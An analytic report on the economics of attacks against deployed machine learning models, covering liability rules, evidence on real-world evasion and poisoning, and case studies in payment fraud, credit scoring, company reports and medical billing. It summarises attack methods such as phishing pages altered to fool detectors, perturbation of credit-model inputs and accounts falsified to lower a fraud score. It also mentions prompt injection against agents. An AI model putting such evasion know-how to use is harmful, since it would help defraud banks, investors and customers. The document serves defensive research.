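The cost c_a is the deployer's loss from a successful attack, which may be much smaller than the victim's. If a bank's fraud model lets through a theft of £1,000 and the customer bears the loss, the bank may lose only £20 in staff time. If an ordinary error costs the bank £5, the ratio of the two costs is 4, and hardening that needs a ratio of 55 is not worthwhile. If the law makes the bank refund half the money, the ratio rises to 104 and the same hardening is worthwhile.

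An insurer can pass the cost of fraudulent claims on to its customers through higher premiums, at least if its rivals lose as much to fraud. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale may even profit when fake reviews lead people to buy, until buyers stop trusting it. Companies in this position have less reason to defend their models, so the models stay easy to attack, and the people who lose money have no control over the defences.

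In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending him money. British payment firms used to follow a voluntary code on refunds, but since October 2024 they have had to reimburse eligible victims, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the liability (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Over the first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in the cases the rule covers (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The regulator saw no indication that people had become significantly less cautious.

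The regulator also commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Frontier Economics. *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that APP losses over Faster Payments, a British bank transfer system, fell by about 21% after the change, or £73 million a year, which implies losses of roughly £350 million a year beforehand. The firms with the most fraud before the rule improved the most, which the Payment Systems Regulator takes as a clear sign that the incentives are working. Firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the overall fall. The evaluation covers only the first year, and Frontier Economics cautions that reporting lags prevent conclusions about long-running scams.

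Still, it is good evidence that firms do more to prevent fraud when they have to pay for the losses. It is only indirect evidence about hardening models, because APP scams deceive the customer, and firms may have responded with warnings, delays or closed accounts as well as with better models.

### Legal duties

A law can also require a defence even if the defence isn't profitable. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. It calls for protection against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

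This duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards body time to publish detailed standards. Regulators will presume that a provider that follows those standards complies with the Act.

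The word "appropriate" leaves room for weighing costs, and a provider might argue that delays and random checks protect a system better than hardening it would. The duty to resist attacks concerns outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, which fits someone who poisons training data better than someone who pays down her credit card before applying for a loan.

Many of the models that criminals have most reason to mislead fall outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and it does not mention spam filters. How much a bank spends on defending its fraud model will probably depend more on rules about who reimburses the victim than on Article 15.

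## Why many vulnerable models are not attacked

A deployer that leaves its model undefended is counting on attackers to stay away. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or deliberately altered inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues, who quote the prediction, found at the end of 2022 that practitioners still gave such attacks low priority and that evidence of them was scarce. Researchers had by then published thousands of papers on how to mislead models. Perhaps attackers have nothing to gain from most models, or perhaps nobody notices the attacks.

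### What attackers do to deployed systems

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam with four layers of defence. The first looks for signs that a script is doing the posting. The second checks whether the poster obtained the account honestly, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The third looks at behaviour, such as how fast an account acts and whom it contacts. The fourth is a classifier that judges the picture or text itself, which research papers usually treat as the whole defence. A spammer whom Facebook blocks usually cannot tell which layer caught him, and an account that looks slightly suspicious at one layer may face a lower posting limit at another.

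The case study doesn't include numbers for any layer, but suppose each of the four lets through a fifth of all spam, independently of the others. Then 0.16% gets past all of them. A spammer who could fool the last classifier every time would raise that to 0.8%, and Facebook would still stop more than 99% of what he sent. So a flaw in an image model can be of little use to a spammer. Most of what reaches the last layer is also small in scale and comes from real users who break the rules on nudity or hate speech, and few of them would have reason to study the model.

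The researchers' second case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which examines screenshots for signs that a page imitates a well-known site. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and left 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers checked 4,600 of these pages before they had found 100 that a phisher might have altered to confuse the detector. The other pages they checked had confused it for innocent reasons, such as a company's new logo.

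Laboratory attacks generally use gradients, which measure how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The 100 pages showed no clear sign that phishers had used them. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the image on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company's name. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

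Apruzzese and colleagues concede that only the phishers could say for certain how they made the pages. A bigger weakness is that the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A phisher with a very good method would have got a confident verdict of "harmless", so no analyst would have seen his page. The study is good evidence that many phishers use crude tricks, but only weak evidence that none uses better ones. It also shows that this detector did have attackers, and that they didn't need laboratory methods.

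Their third case, the 2021 phishing contest, shows that people can beat every detector when they have a reason to try harder. Criminals may have had no such reason. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that so many common attacks already got past detectors that he saw no reason to prioritise this kind. He added that optimising an input takes a criminal little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no pattern for defenders to spot.

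### Where researchers have looked

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences to them, from the four leading computer security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% used images, and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, which are standard datasets that researchers share. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real system, and 27% never mentioned cost.

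Most of the evidence that models are exploitable comes from image classifiers, but the attackers with the clearest motives are trying to get past spam filters, fraud models and malware detectors. Many companies store their data in tables and may use simpler algorithms than neural networks. Studies of altered photographs are therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could mislead a bank's model of card payments.

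A working group at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar discussed why researchers stay with benchmarks. According to the report by Biggio and colleagues, owners rarely open their systems to outsiders, getting permission can take months, and testing without it can lead to legal trouble. If an attack works, the owner fixes the flaw, nobody can repeat the experiment, and the paper attracts little attention. The group listed four such papers, each with fewer than 60 citations. Researchers therefore have reasons to avoid the systems that criminals might prefer.

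### Eight supposed real-world cases

Raff and colleagues collected examples that others had presented as real attacks on models, and asked whether each took place outside a laboratory and whether anyone meant harm. Most came from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. After they left out cases without independent details and attacks that people had carried out entirely by hand, such as the one on Tay, eight remained.

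| Case | What happened | What Raff and colleagues say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers found features that the product trusted and added them to malware, which then passed as harmless. | The finders reported the flaw, and there was no confirmed criminal use. |
| Translation service | Academics copied a model by training on its answers. | They copied one pair of languages. A full copy would take over 5,000 repetitions, so building a new service makes more sense. |
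| Face recognition company | A badly configured web service exposed its code and training data. | This was a lapse in basic security, and outsiders reported it. |
| Patch on a hat | A printed pattern stopped a system from recognising the wearer. | The patch draws attention to someone who wants to hide. |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to find messages that would pass. | Other parts of the product still worked, and the finders reported the flaw. |
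| Voice login | Academics played a sound that made a system accept the wrong speaker. | The attack seems to need a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone. |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals fooled face recognition and took $77 million. | The attack was real, but better identity checks would have prevented much of it. |
| Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results. | Google's market position hardly changed. Microsoft denied the account. |

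The tax office case is the only one in which criminals set out to steal money by misleading a model and succeeded. In the other cases, easier methods were often available. Malware authors, for example, can hide their code with off-the-shelf packing tools, without calculating anything.

Some of the reasons for discounting a case concern whether an attacker would benefit. The hat is a poor disguise, and a thief gains little from one pair of languages. Other reasons only concern who found the flaw first, and an application can still attract attackers when an honest person finds its flaw. Criminals want to get malware past antivirus products, and Raff and colleagues agree that attackers have clear reasons to act in cases like Cylance. Leaving out manual attacks also excludes the low-effort methods that real attackers seem to prefer, so the list understates how often people mislead models on purpose.

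### Altered road signs

An attack on road sign recognition could kill people, but it is unclear who would gain from it. Researchers have put stickers on stop signs that made image classifiers read them as speed limit signs. Apruzzese and colleagues describe another experiment in which flat images of people made real self-driving cars stop, because the developers had sensibly tuned the cars to be careful around anything with a human outline.

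Making a car miss a stop sign gives a thief nothing to sell. A rival carmaker might win customers if a competitor's cars crashed, but its staff would risk prison. Someone who wants to cause a crash can take the sign down, which requires no knowledge of the model and endangers human drivers too. Residents who want slower traffic can put up a false speed limit sign, which also works on human drivers. An extortionist could demand money from a carmaker, but the carmaker could respond by updating the software in every car at once.

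Protest and amusement remain as motives. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This cost almost nothing and drew a large audience, much as the attack on Tay did. The cones may not have misled any learned component, since a car with an object on its bonnet arguably ought to stop. But people with a grievance against driverless cars had an easier way to stop them than altering road signs.

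None of Raff and colleagues' eight cases involves a road sign. In a survey discussed below, two people reported that image recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but they doubted that the errors were deliberate. Dirt, graffiti and a sticker designed to fool the model can all cause the same mistake, so an attack could pass for an accident. The weak motive for attacking road signs is therefore a better reason to expect few attacks than the lack of confirmed ones.

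### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as security, health and government. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. One security analyst worried more about targeted phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and two named altered inputs. The researchers suspect that the fame of the chatbot Tay partly explains the concern about poisoning. No organisation chose altered physical objects such as road signs, but none of them made cars or drones.

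These answers measure worry. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is a better source on actual attacks. It collected 139 anonymous questionnaires, in which 24 people (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system at work. Only five of them (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on a model. Six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. The other nine gave too little detail to classify.

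Two of the five are the doubtful cases with vehicles. In a third, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. A fourth person wrote vaguely of models retrained to give false outputs. The fifth described employees who feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged their task of labelling training data. The job seekers and the labellers had an obvious interest in the outcome and do not resemble professional criminals.

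Many respondents explained why they thought an attack was irrelevant to them. On evasion, 11 said that outsiders could not reach the model's inputs, which is a claim that the model is not exploitable. Seven doubted that anyone would want to attack it, which is a claim that the application is unattractive. Grosse and colleagues also found no significant relation between an organisation's sector, size or experience with models and who had seen a circumvention. This is only weak evidence against the idea that some applications attract more attacks than others. Only 24 people had seen a circumvention, most of them had not described an attack on a model, and the two largest sectors had 18 and 15 respondents, so the survey could have missed even a large difference.

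Kathrin Grosse presented this survey and 15 longer interviews at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar. According to Biggio and colleagues, she reported that both studies had found real cases of poisoning and evasion, but that "neither attack seems frequent (yet)". A third of the interviewees were concerned about such attacks. The interviewees were an unusual group, since nine of the 14 who described their background had a doctorate and six had some background in security, according to *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021).

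People's concern about attacks on models varies with their background. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. Those with education or work experience in security were more concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but Grosse and colleagues also found that people who knew more about these attacks worried more. Levels of concern may therefore reflect training more than how often attacks happen.

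### Counts of incidents

Newer incident counts are much larger, but they mostly measure harm from AI rather than attacks on models. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about such harm, gained fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index that Globaia cites. It added up to 148 incidents in May, June and July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618 (AI Incident Database, 2026), though some may have happened earlier.

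TechRound (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 346 incidents for 2025, of which 179 were deepfakes (faked images, video or voices). Deepfakes normally deceive people and attack models only in special cases, such as the fraud on the Chinese tax office. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share resulting from AI systems' lack of capability or robustness fell. The growth in incidents therefore mainly reflects more people using AI against other people.

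Apruzzese and colleagues searched the same database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because journalists writing about a fooled model have little reason to use either term.

MITRE's ATLAS is closer to the subject. It contained 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), and an undated page by the training company EC-Council gives 57. MITRE (2026) says that one of its projects added more than 20 and expanded coverage of language models and agents, which are AI systems that take actions for their users. Some of the case studies record demonstrations by researchers rather than crimes. More usefully, MITRE now labels each technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test,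 and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. Counting the realized techniques for each application would come close to giving a list of attractive targets.

Two smaller collections of evidence are consistent with the surveys. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, gathered 32 AI security incidents and traced many to a failure to follow ordinary security practice. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts and found relatively few documented attacks on AI systems in operation. They say attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers' software. But they cite Apruzzese and Grosse for this, so it is not independent confirmation, and the preference may not hold for the newest systems.

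### Missing records

An attack reaches a public database only if the victim notices it, recognises it as an attack on the model, and discloses it. Suppose 100 attacks on some type of model succeed in a year. If victims notice 30% of them, recognise 30% of those as attacks and disclose 10% of those, each attack has a 0.9% chance of leaving a public record. The chance that none of the 100 leaves a record is about 40%. If victims disclosed every attack they recognised, that chance would be less than one in 10,000.

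Detection, attribution and public reporting of attacks are all weak at present. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that organisations have no clear way to detect attacks that alter a model's inputs or to trace who carried them out. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that most incident databases rely on media articles, not on reports from the organisations involved. In April 2025, MITRE opened a site where companies can report attacks in confidence (Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*). That may help defenders, but confidential reports do not appear in public counts.

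The law fills only part of the gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised system does not trigger this duty unless harm results. The Act's high-risk list also leaves out fraud detection, so a bank would generally not have to report under this rule that a thief had fooled its fraud model. They cite European aviation as a better example, where crews and companies must report certain events, and the rules protect them from punishment and remove identifying details.

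The lack of attacks on many vulnerable models may also be temporary. AI has already made it easier to write convincing messages and break into networks. Prompt injection needs no gradients, because the attacker writes instructions in ordinary language. Agents also give attackers more to gain, since an agent may be able to read its user's email or run code. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a growing number of incidents that involve agents, and list security flaws in products such as GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. A flaw shows only that a product can be exploited, not that anyone has attacked it, but attacks are getting easier and the possible gain is rising, so the lack of attacks in the past is a poor guide to the future.

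### Telling unattractive from undetected

The most direct way to tell whether attacks are absent or undetected is the random check that Raff and colleagues recommend for estimating the share of attacks. If skilled reviewers examine a random sample of the inputs the model accepted and find no manipulation, the application probably doesn't attract attackers, at least for now. If they find attacks, the earlier lack of reports was due to poor detection.

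Some losses are discovered even if nobody checks for them. When a thief empties an account, the customer complains whether or not the fraud model raised an alarm, so a lack of complaints is evidence that few such attacks succeed. A lack of complaints means little for a model that ranks job applicants, because rejected candidates cannot see who took their place.

Strategic users may leave a trace in the scores. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score 600 or more, and about 100 people get each score from 590 to 610, except that 180 get exactly 600 and unusually few score just below it. Some of the people at 600 probably found a way to raise their scores. They may have gamed the score or improved their finances, but either way they are responding to the rule. A series of near-identical inputs from one source is another sign of strategic behavior. When criminals sell a tool for beating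 a certain type of model, that is also evidence that somebody is willing to pay for it.

A carmaker could use similar checks on road signs. Cars with cameras can record the signs they pass, and staff could examine a random sample of those that the software misread. Dirt and graffiti fall more or less anywhere on a sign, so if stickers kept turning up on exactly the parts that the classifier relies on most, on signs in many places, their placement would probably not be accidental.

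## Finance

Attacks in finance are better documented than attacks on road signs, because banks have to account for stolen money. Finance also uses machine learning in several ways, and different people have reasons to manipulate each one. A thief wants a bank's fraud model to approve a payment, and a borrower wants a higher credit score. A company wants investors' software to rate its annual report favourably, and a speculator might want trading programs to act on false news.

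### Payment fraud

A fraud model scores each payment as it is made, and the bank then allows it, blocks it or asks for more proof. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the British banks' trade association compiles from its members' records, counts £1.28 billion stolen through payment fraud in 2025, in a record 4.1 million cases. Banks stopped another £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, meaning payments that the account holder had not approved, or 70p of every £1 attempted. That figure includes fraud stopped by passcodes and staff as well as by models, and it may be too high, because a bank could record £1,500 of prevented fraud if a thief tries a £500 payment three times before giving up.

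The average loss in a case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. In 2025, the number of cases rose by 11%, while the total stolen hardly changed. UK Finance attributes much of the fall in average loss to one-time passcodes, which customers enter to confirm a purchase. Thieves may also keep amounts small to avoid attention, but it is not possible to tell from these figures how much each factor contributed. Criminals now often trick customers into revealing a passcode and use it to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone.

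Criminals can also get money from stolen cards without a money mule. A criminal advertises a discounted product on a fake social media profile. When a shopper orders it, the criminal buys the product from a real shop with a stolen card and keeps the shopper's payment.

APP scams, in which the customer sends the money himself, bring in far more per case, about £2,300 on average. Losses from them rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Fake invoices and similar tricks, which divert a payment meant for somebody else, fell from over half of these losses in 2020 to under a quarter. Banks can warn a customer when the name on an account does not match, but this does little against fake investments because the victim intends to pay the account the criminal provides. Losses from investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35%, to £437 million, although some of the scams reported in 2025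 had begun years earlier.

A payment of this sort gives a fraud model much the same data as an honest one, because the right customer makes it on his own phone with the right password. The scammer does not need to know how the model works. UK Finance adds that investment scams often start with small payments, which make the larger ones that follow harder to detect. The small payments are presumably meant to win the victim's trust, but they also give the model a history in which paying this recipient is normal.

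The trend is similar elsewhere in Europe. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) and the European Banking Authority reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.4 billion in 2022 to €4.2 billion in 2024. They found that a 2020 rule requiring stronger proof of identity had helped reduce fraud, but that criminals were increasingly manipulating payers.

Banks cannot block every unusual payment, because fraud, like intrusion, is rare. In Ireland it affects about one payment in 10,000, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), so a model that wrongly stopped one honest payment in 1,000 would probably stop more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Banks therefore have to let some suspicious payments through, which gives an opportunity to thieves who are content with small sums.

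British banks refund almost all card fraud. In 2025 they also returned £354.3 million to people who had sent money to scammers, or 61% of those losses, according to Neopay, a payments consultancy. Unlike a reversal, a refund comes out of the bank's own money and leaves the thief with what he took, so refunds alone do not make fraud less profitable. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*, so banks there have had less reason to spend money on the problem.

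### Credit scoring

A borrower who intends to repay gains less from misleading a credit model than a thief gains from misleading a fraud model, because she has to pay the money back. She is a strategic user, and her gain is a lower interest rate or a loan she would otherwise have been refused. A fraudster who never intends to repay keeps the whole loan if the lender cannot find him.

Some fraudsters apply for credit in a real person's name. UK Finance counts £54 million of losses in 2025 from criminals who opened or took over card accounts with stolen personal details, down from £79 million in 2023. Others use a synthetic identity, which combines real details with invented ones. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection and sponsored the UK Finance report, write in its foreword that criminals use synthetic identities and fake selfies to get past identity checks.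 The report gives no loss figure for synthetic identities. These losses are hard to count because there is no impersonated person to report the fraud, and the lender may write off the loan as an ordinary bad debt.

A loan applicant also gets worse feedback than a card thief. She usually gets a quick decision, but in many countries each application is recorded on her credit file, so testing the model repeatedly can lower her score. The lender may not find out for months or years whether a loan was a mistake.

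Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, tested how far an attacker could mislead a credit model, in this case a small neural network. The simulated attacker could read all the model's internal settings and shift each adjustable input by up to 0.05 standard deviations. For example, if card balances had a standard deviation of £4,000, the attacker could change a balance by up to £200. Before the attack, the model had a 73.5% chance of rating a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The attack reduced that chance to 65.8% and raised the portfolio's expected loss by about 5%.

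The 5% rise in expected loss seems to be in the model's forecast and is probably not money a lender would lose. Expected loss is each borrower's probability of default multiplied by the amount at stake and the share the lender would fail to recover. The attack changed only the model's inputs, not the borrowers or their debts. Baviskar also found that the attacked model overestimated defaults among the people it rated riskiest, which fits this reading. The real damage would depend on which bad borrowers got loans and which good ones the lender turned away.

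The attack also pushed every case towards the wrong answer. It made defaulters look safe, which a fraudster would want, but it also made reliable borrowers look risky, which no applicant wants. A rival lender might want that, but it would have to tamper with other people's applications.

An ordinary applicant is unlikely to have full access to the model, though a dishonest employee might. This access may matter less than it seems, because it is common knowledge that low balances and punctual payments help, and the chatbots that Xie and colleagues tested raised simulated applicants' scores without seeing the decision rule. Changing the inputs is harder, because a lender usually gets the repayment history from a credit bureau, and the applicant cannot edit it. Baviskar kept fields such as date of birth fixed, but concedes that the limits on the attacker did not cover rules that link several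 fields, such as the need for a payment history to stay consistent over time.

Adversarial training raised the model's ranking score only slightly, from 73.5% to 74.3% on unaltered applications and from 65.8% to 66.6% under attack, so the attack still lowered the score by nearly eight points. The training did make the model's forecasts of default much more accurate under attack, which would matter to a lender that uses them to set interest rates.

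### Company reports written for machines

Companies listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Investment funds download these reports in bulk and use software to judge whether their tone is positive or negative. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) asked in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* whether companies changed their wording in response. Machine downloads of the reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

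The simplest software counts the negative words in a report. For years researchers took these words from a general Harvard dictionary, which lists "liability" as negative although accountants use the word neutrally. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for finance, which became the standard. Cao and colleagues treated its publication as a natural experiment. If companies were writing for machines, those with the most machine readers should have started to avoid the words on the new list.

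The study covered 324,607 reports and classed an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day. After 2011, companies with machine downloads one standard deviation higher cut the listed words' share of their text by an extra 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points, about 5% of the average share. In a 50,000-word report, roughly 1,000 words would be on the list, and about 50 of those would disappear. Words that only the Harvard dictionary calls negative did not become rarer, so companies may have used them as substitutes. Among all companies, the words that declined most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined".

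This is the best field evidence in finance that people change the text they give a model because a model will process it. Companies with many machine readers and companies with few followed similar trends until 2011, which makes it less likely that they were already diverging. However, Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online in 2009, so companies could have reacted before 2011. Machines also download more reports from large companies with a lot of news, so the two groups differ in other ways. A later test supports the same conclusion. After Google released BERT, a language model that classifies whole sentences, in 2018, companies with more shareholders equipped to use AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT rates as negative.

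The companies cut negative words more if they were about to raise money, and less if they were in industries with a high risk of lawsuits. Managers can profit from a higher share price because it makes raising capital cheaper and increases the value of their own shares. The word list is public, so they can score a draft for free before anyone else reads it, and some investor relations departments reportedly do this. The regulator can punish a false statement, but it can do little about a company that chooses a gentler word.

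Luke Ellis, chief executive of Man Group, an investment firm that itself manages money with algorithms, took coaching to avoid saying words that algorithms might pick up. Cao and colleagues also found that the tone score predicted share returns less well after 2011. Companies' more careful wording may have caused this, though trading signals commonly weaken after publication because more people trade on them.

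### Falsifying the figures

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025) worked with accountants and a lawyer to find out how much a company could fraudulently change its reported numbers without looking suspicious. They simulated attempts to raise a company's earnings per share, which attract investors, while lowering its M-score, a widely used measure of the risk that a company has manipulated its accounts. The M-score combines eight ratios, such as sales growth, in a published linear formula. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

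The attacker could use five kinds of illegal accounting. For example, he could invent sales that customers supposedly hadn't paid for yet, record repairs as purchases of equipment, or overstate the stock in the warehouse to make the goods sold seem to have cost less. Each item could change by at most 40%, and the accounts still had to add up. The data came from 402 companies with confirmed fraud, so some of the starting figures were probably already false.

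Inflating earnings conflicts with lowering the M-score, a fraud score, because most ways of inflating earnings also raise it. Standard attack methods achieved both goals in at most 13% of company-years. The new method, which focuses on whichever goal is further from being met, achieved both in 49% to 66%, depending on how much each item could change. The paper's main finding is that in about half of cases a company could inflate earnings by 100% to 200% while cutting its fraud score by 15%.

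Averaged over all years, including failures, the rise in earnings was 33% to 58%. The larger headline figures use an unusual measure, which divides the change in earnings by the average size of the earnings before and after, and can never exceed 200%. A company that turns a loss of one cent a share into a profit of one cent gets 200%. Struggling companies have the strongest motive to cheat and often report losses, so a figure near 200% need not mean a large sum of invented profit. The 15% cut in the fraud score could matter more, because it would move a company's score from −1.70, which looks suspicious, to about −1.98, which does not.

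A company can realistically have full knowledge of the model, since the M-score formula is public and the company writes its own accounts. But the simulation gave companies an unrealistic advantage by choosing the changes for all of their years together, whereas a real finance director has to settle this year's figures before knowing next year's.

Raff and colleagues also checked the falsified accounts against another published fraud score. At the 40% limit, the attacker reached all his goals in 63% of years when he had planned for both scores, but in only 34% when he had planned for the M-score alone. A regulator that kept one of its scores secret might therefore stop nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise work.

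The paper points out that the method does not help a company get past an audit. An auditor who counts the stock in the warehouse isn't affected by how well the accounts score. Journalists and investors may also notice that the company's story does not fit its numbers. The paper adds that finance directors lack the skills to run such an attack, but this is the weakest barrier, because an AI system can now write most of the code.

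### False news and trading programs

Some trading programs buy and sell within seconds of a headline, so someone who places a bet beforehand could profit from false news. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. On 22 May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on the same site, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, briefly fell by about 0.3%. On 7 April 2025 a false report of a 90-day pause in US tariffs lifted the index by several percent before the White House denied it.

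It is hard to tell how much of these movements came from learned models, since people were trading on the same reports. Profit does not seem to have been the main motive. The group that claimed responsibility for the 2013 hack supported the Syrian government, and the tariff story apparently began as a misreading of a television interview.

Someone who bet $1 million on a fall just before the 2013 post and closed the bet at the lowest point would have made about $10,000 before costs, and could have multiplied this with borrowed money. But brokers know their customers' names, regulators can look for large bets placed just before a hoax, and a court can order the profits returned. The price of a thinly traded share, like those some spammers promoted, is easier to move.

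Planting mildly favourable stories would attract less attention but may earn little. *Time Variation in the News–Returns Relationship* covers S&P 500 companies from 1996 to 2018. When a company's news was one standard deviation better than usual, its shares earned an extra 0.019% the next day, or $190 on $1 million. The effect in 2015–2018 was about half as large as in 1996–2000. Trading costs could easily cancel out a gain this small, though these figures exclude the price change on the day of the news, which might be bigger.

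### Ranking the four uses

| Use | Who gains | How the money comes out | Outcome feedback | What others can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Thieves and scammers | Goods, digital wallets, mule accounts | Immediate, on every payment | Banks can reverse some transfers; refunds leave the thief's gain untouched |
| Credit scoring | Borrowers; fraudsters with stolen or invented identities | The loan itself | Quick, but repeated tests can lower the score | The lender can pursue a real borrower, not an invented one |
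| Company reports | Managers and existing shareholders | A higher share price, cheaper capital | Free, before publication | Regulators can punish false figures, not careful wording |
| Trading on news | Speculators; political hackers | Trades through a broker | Within seconds | Prices recover; courts can order profits returned |

Payment fraud ranks highest on these factors. Anyone with a stolen card or a convincing story can get cash from it, attackers learn immediately whether each attempt worked, and a trick that works on one customer of a large bank will probably work on others. Company reports come next. Wording them carefully is legal and costs almost nothing, but nobody has measured how much money it makes for a company. Credit scoring ranks third because most applicants have to repay what they borrow, and trading on news ranks last because the chance to profit is brief and the trades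 leave a trail.

Banks' reported losses support ranking payment fraud first, but they are not evidence that thieves study the models. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that fraud by malware and remote access has declined as criminals exploit human behaviour instead. Both companies have products to sell, but UK Finance's figures also show a rise in scams. Deceiving the customer is usually easier than deceiving the bank's model. The clearest evidence that people adapt to the model itself comes from company reports, where honest managers adjust their wording using a public word list.

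Finance is no longer as neglected as the 2022 Dagstuhl group complained it was. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort published attacks on financial AI into 17 types, from poisoned training data to deepfakes that fool identity checks, and warn that researchers have tested many of the defences only on simplified benchmarks. The Dagstuhl group was probably right that finance attracts attackers. But audits, identity checks and the law have made elaborate attacks less rewarding than simple ones, so a bank that hardened its fraud model against tiny changes to its inputs would still lose money when scammers trick customers into making payments they believe are investments.

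## Healthcare analytics

Software increasingly helps decide who gets paid in American healthcare, as it does in banking. Clinics report diagnoses and treatments to insurers as standard codes, and insurers use software to find claims to refuse. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) called healthcare "a plausible ground zero" for attacks on models outside the laboratory. Their preprint from the year before gives most of their reasons in more detail.

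### Why medicine might be unusually exposed

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues' 2018 preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, bases much of its argument on money. It reports that the United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016 and cites an estimate that medical fraud was as high as $272 billion in 2011. The researchers expected insurers to start requiring a model to confirm certain diagnoses before paying. Anyone who could mislead such a model would then influence payments worth billions of dollars. The spending and fraud totals overstate the incentive to attack models because they include fraud that has nothing to do with models, such as a clinic billing for an operation it never performed, a false claim that could also deceive a human clerk.

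The correct diagnosis is often in dispute, since even specialist radiologists disagree about what some scans show. Random checks work well for refunds, but they are weaker here because a cheat can alter only borderline images. A reviewer who doubts a diagnosis then cannot tell whether the image was altered or radiologists honestly disagree about it.

Medical systems are also slow to change. In 2013 most American hospitals still recorded diagnoses with an international coding scheme published in 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990. Switching cost major health centres up to $20 million each. An attack that works on hospital software might therefore keep working for years, while a way of disguising spam may work for a day. Insurers can probably change their fraud models faster, because the models run on their own computers.

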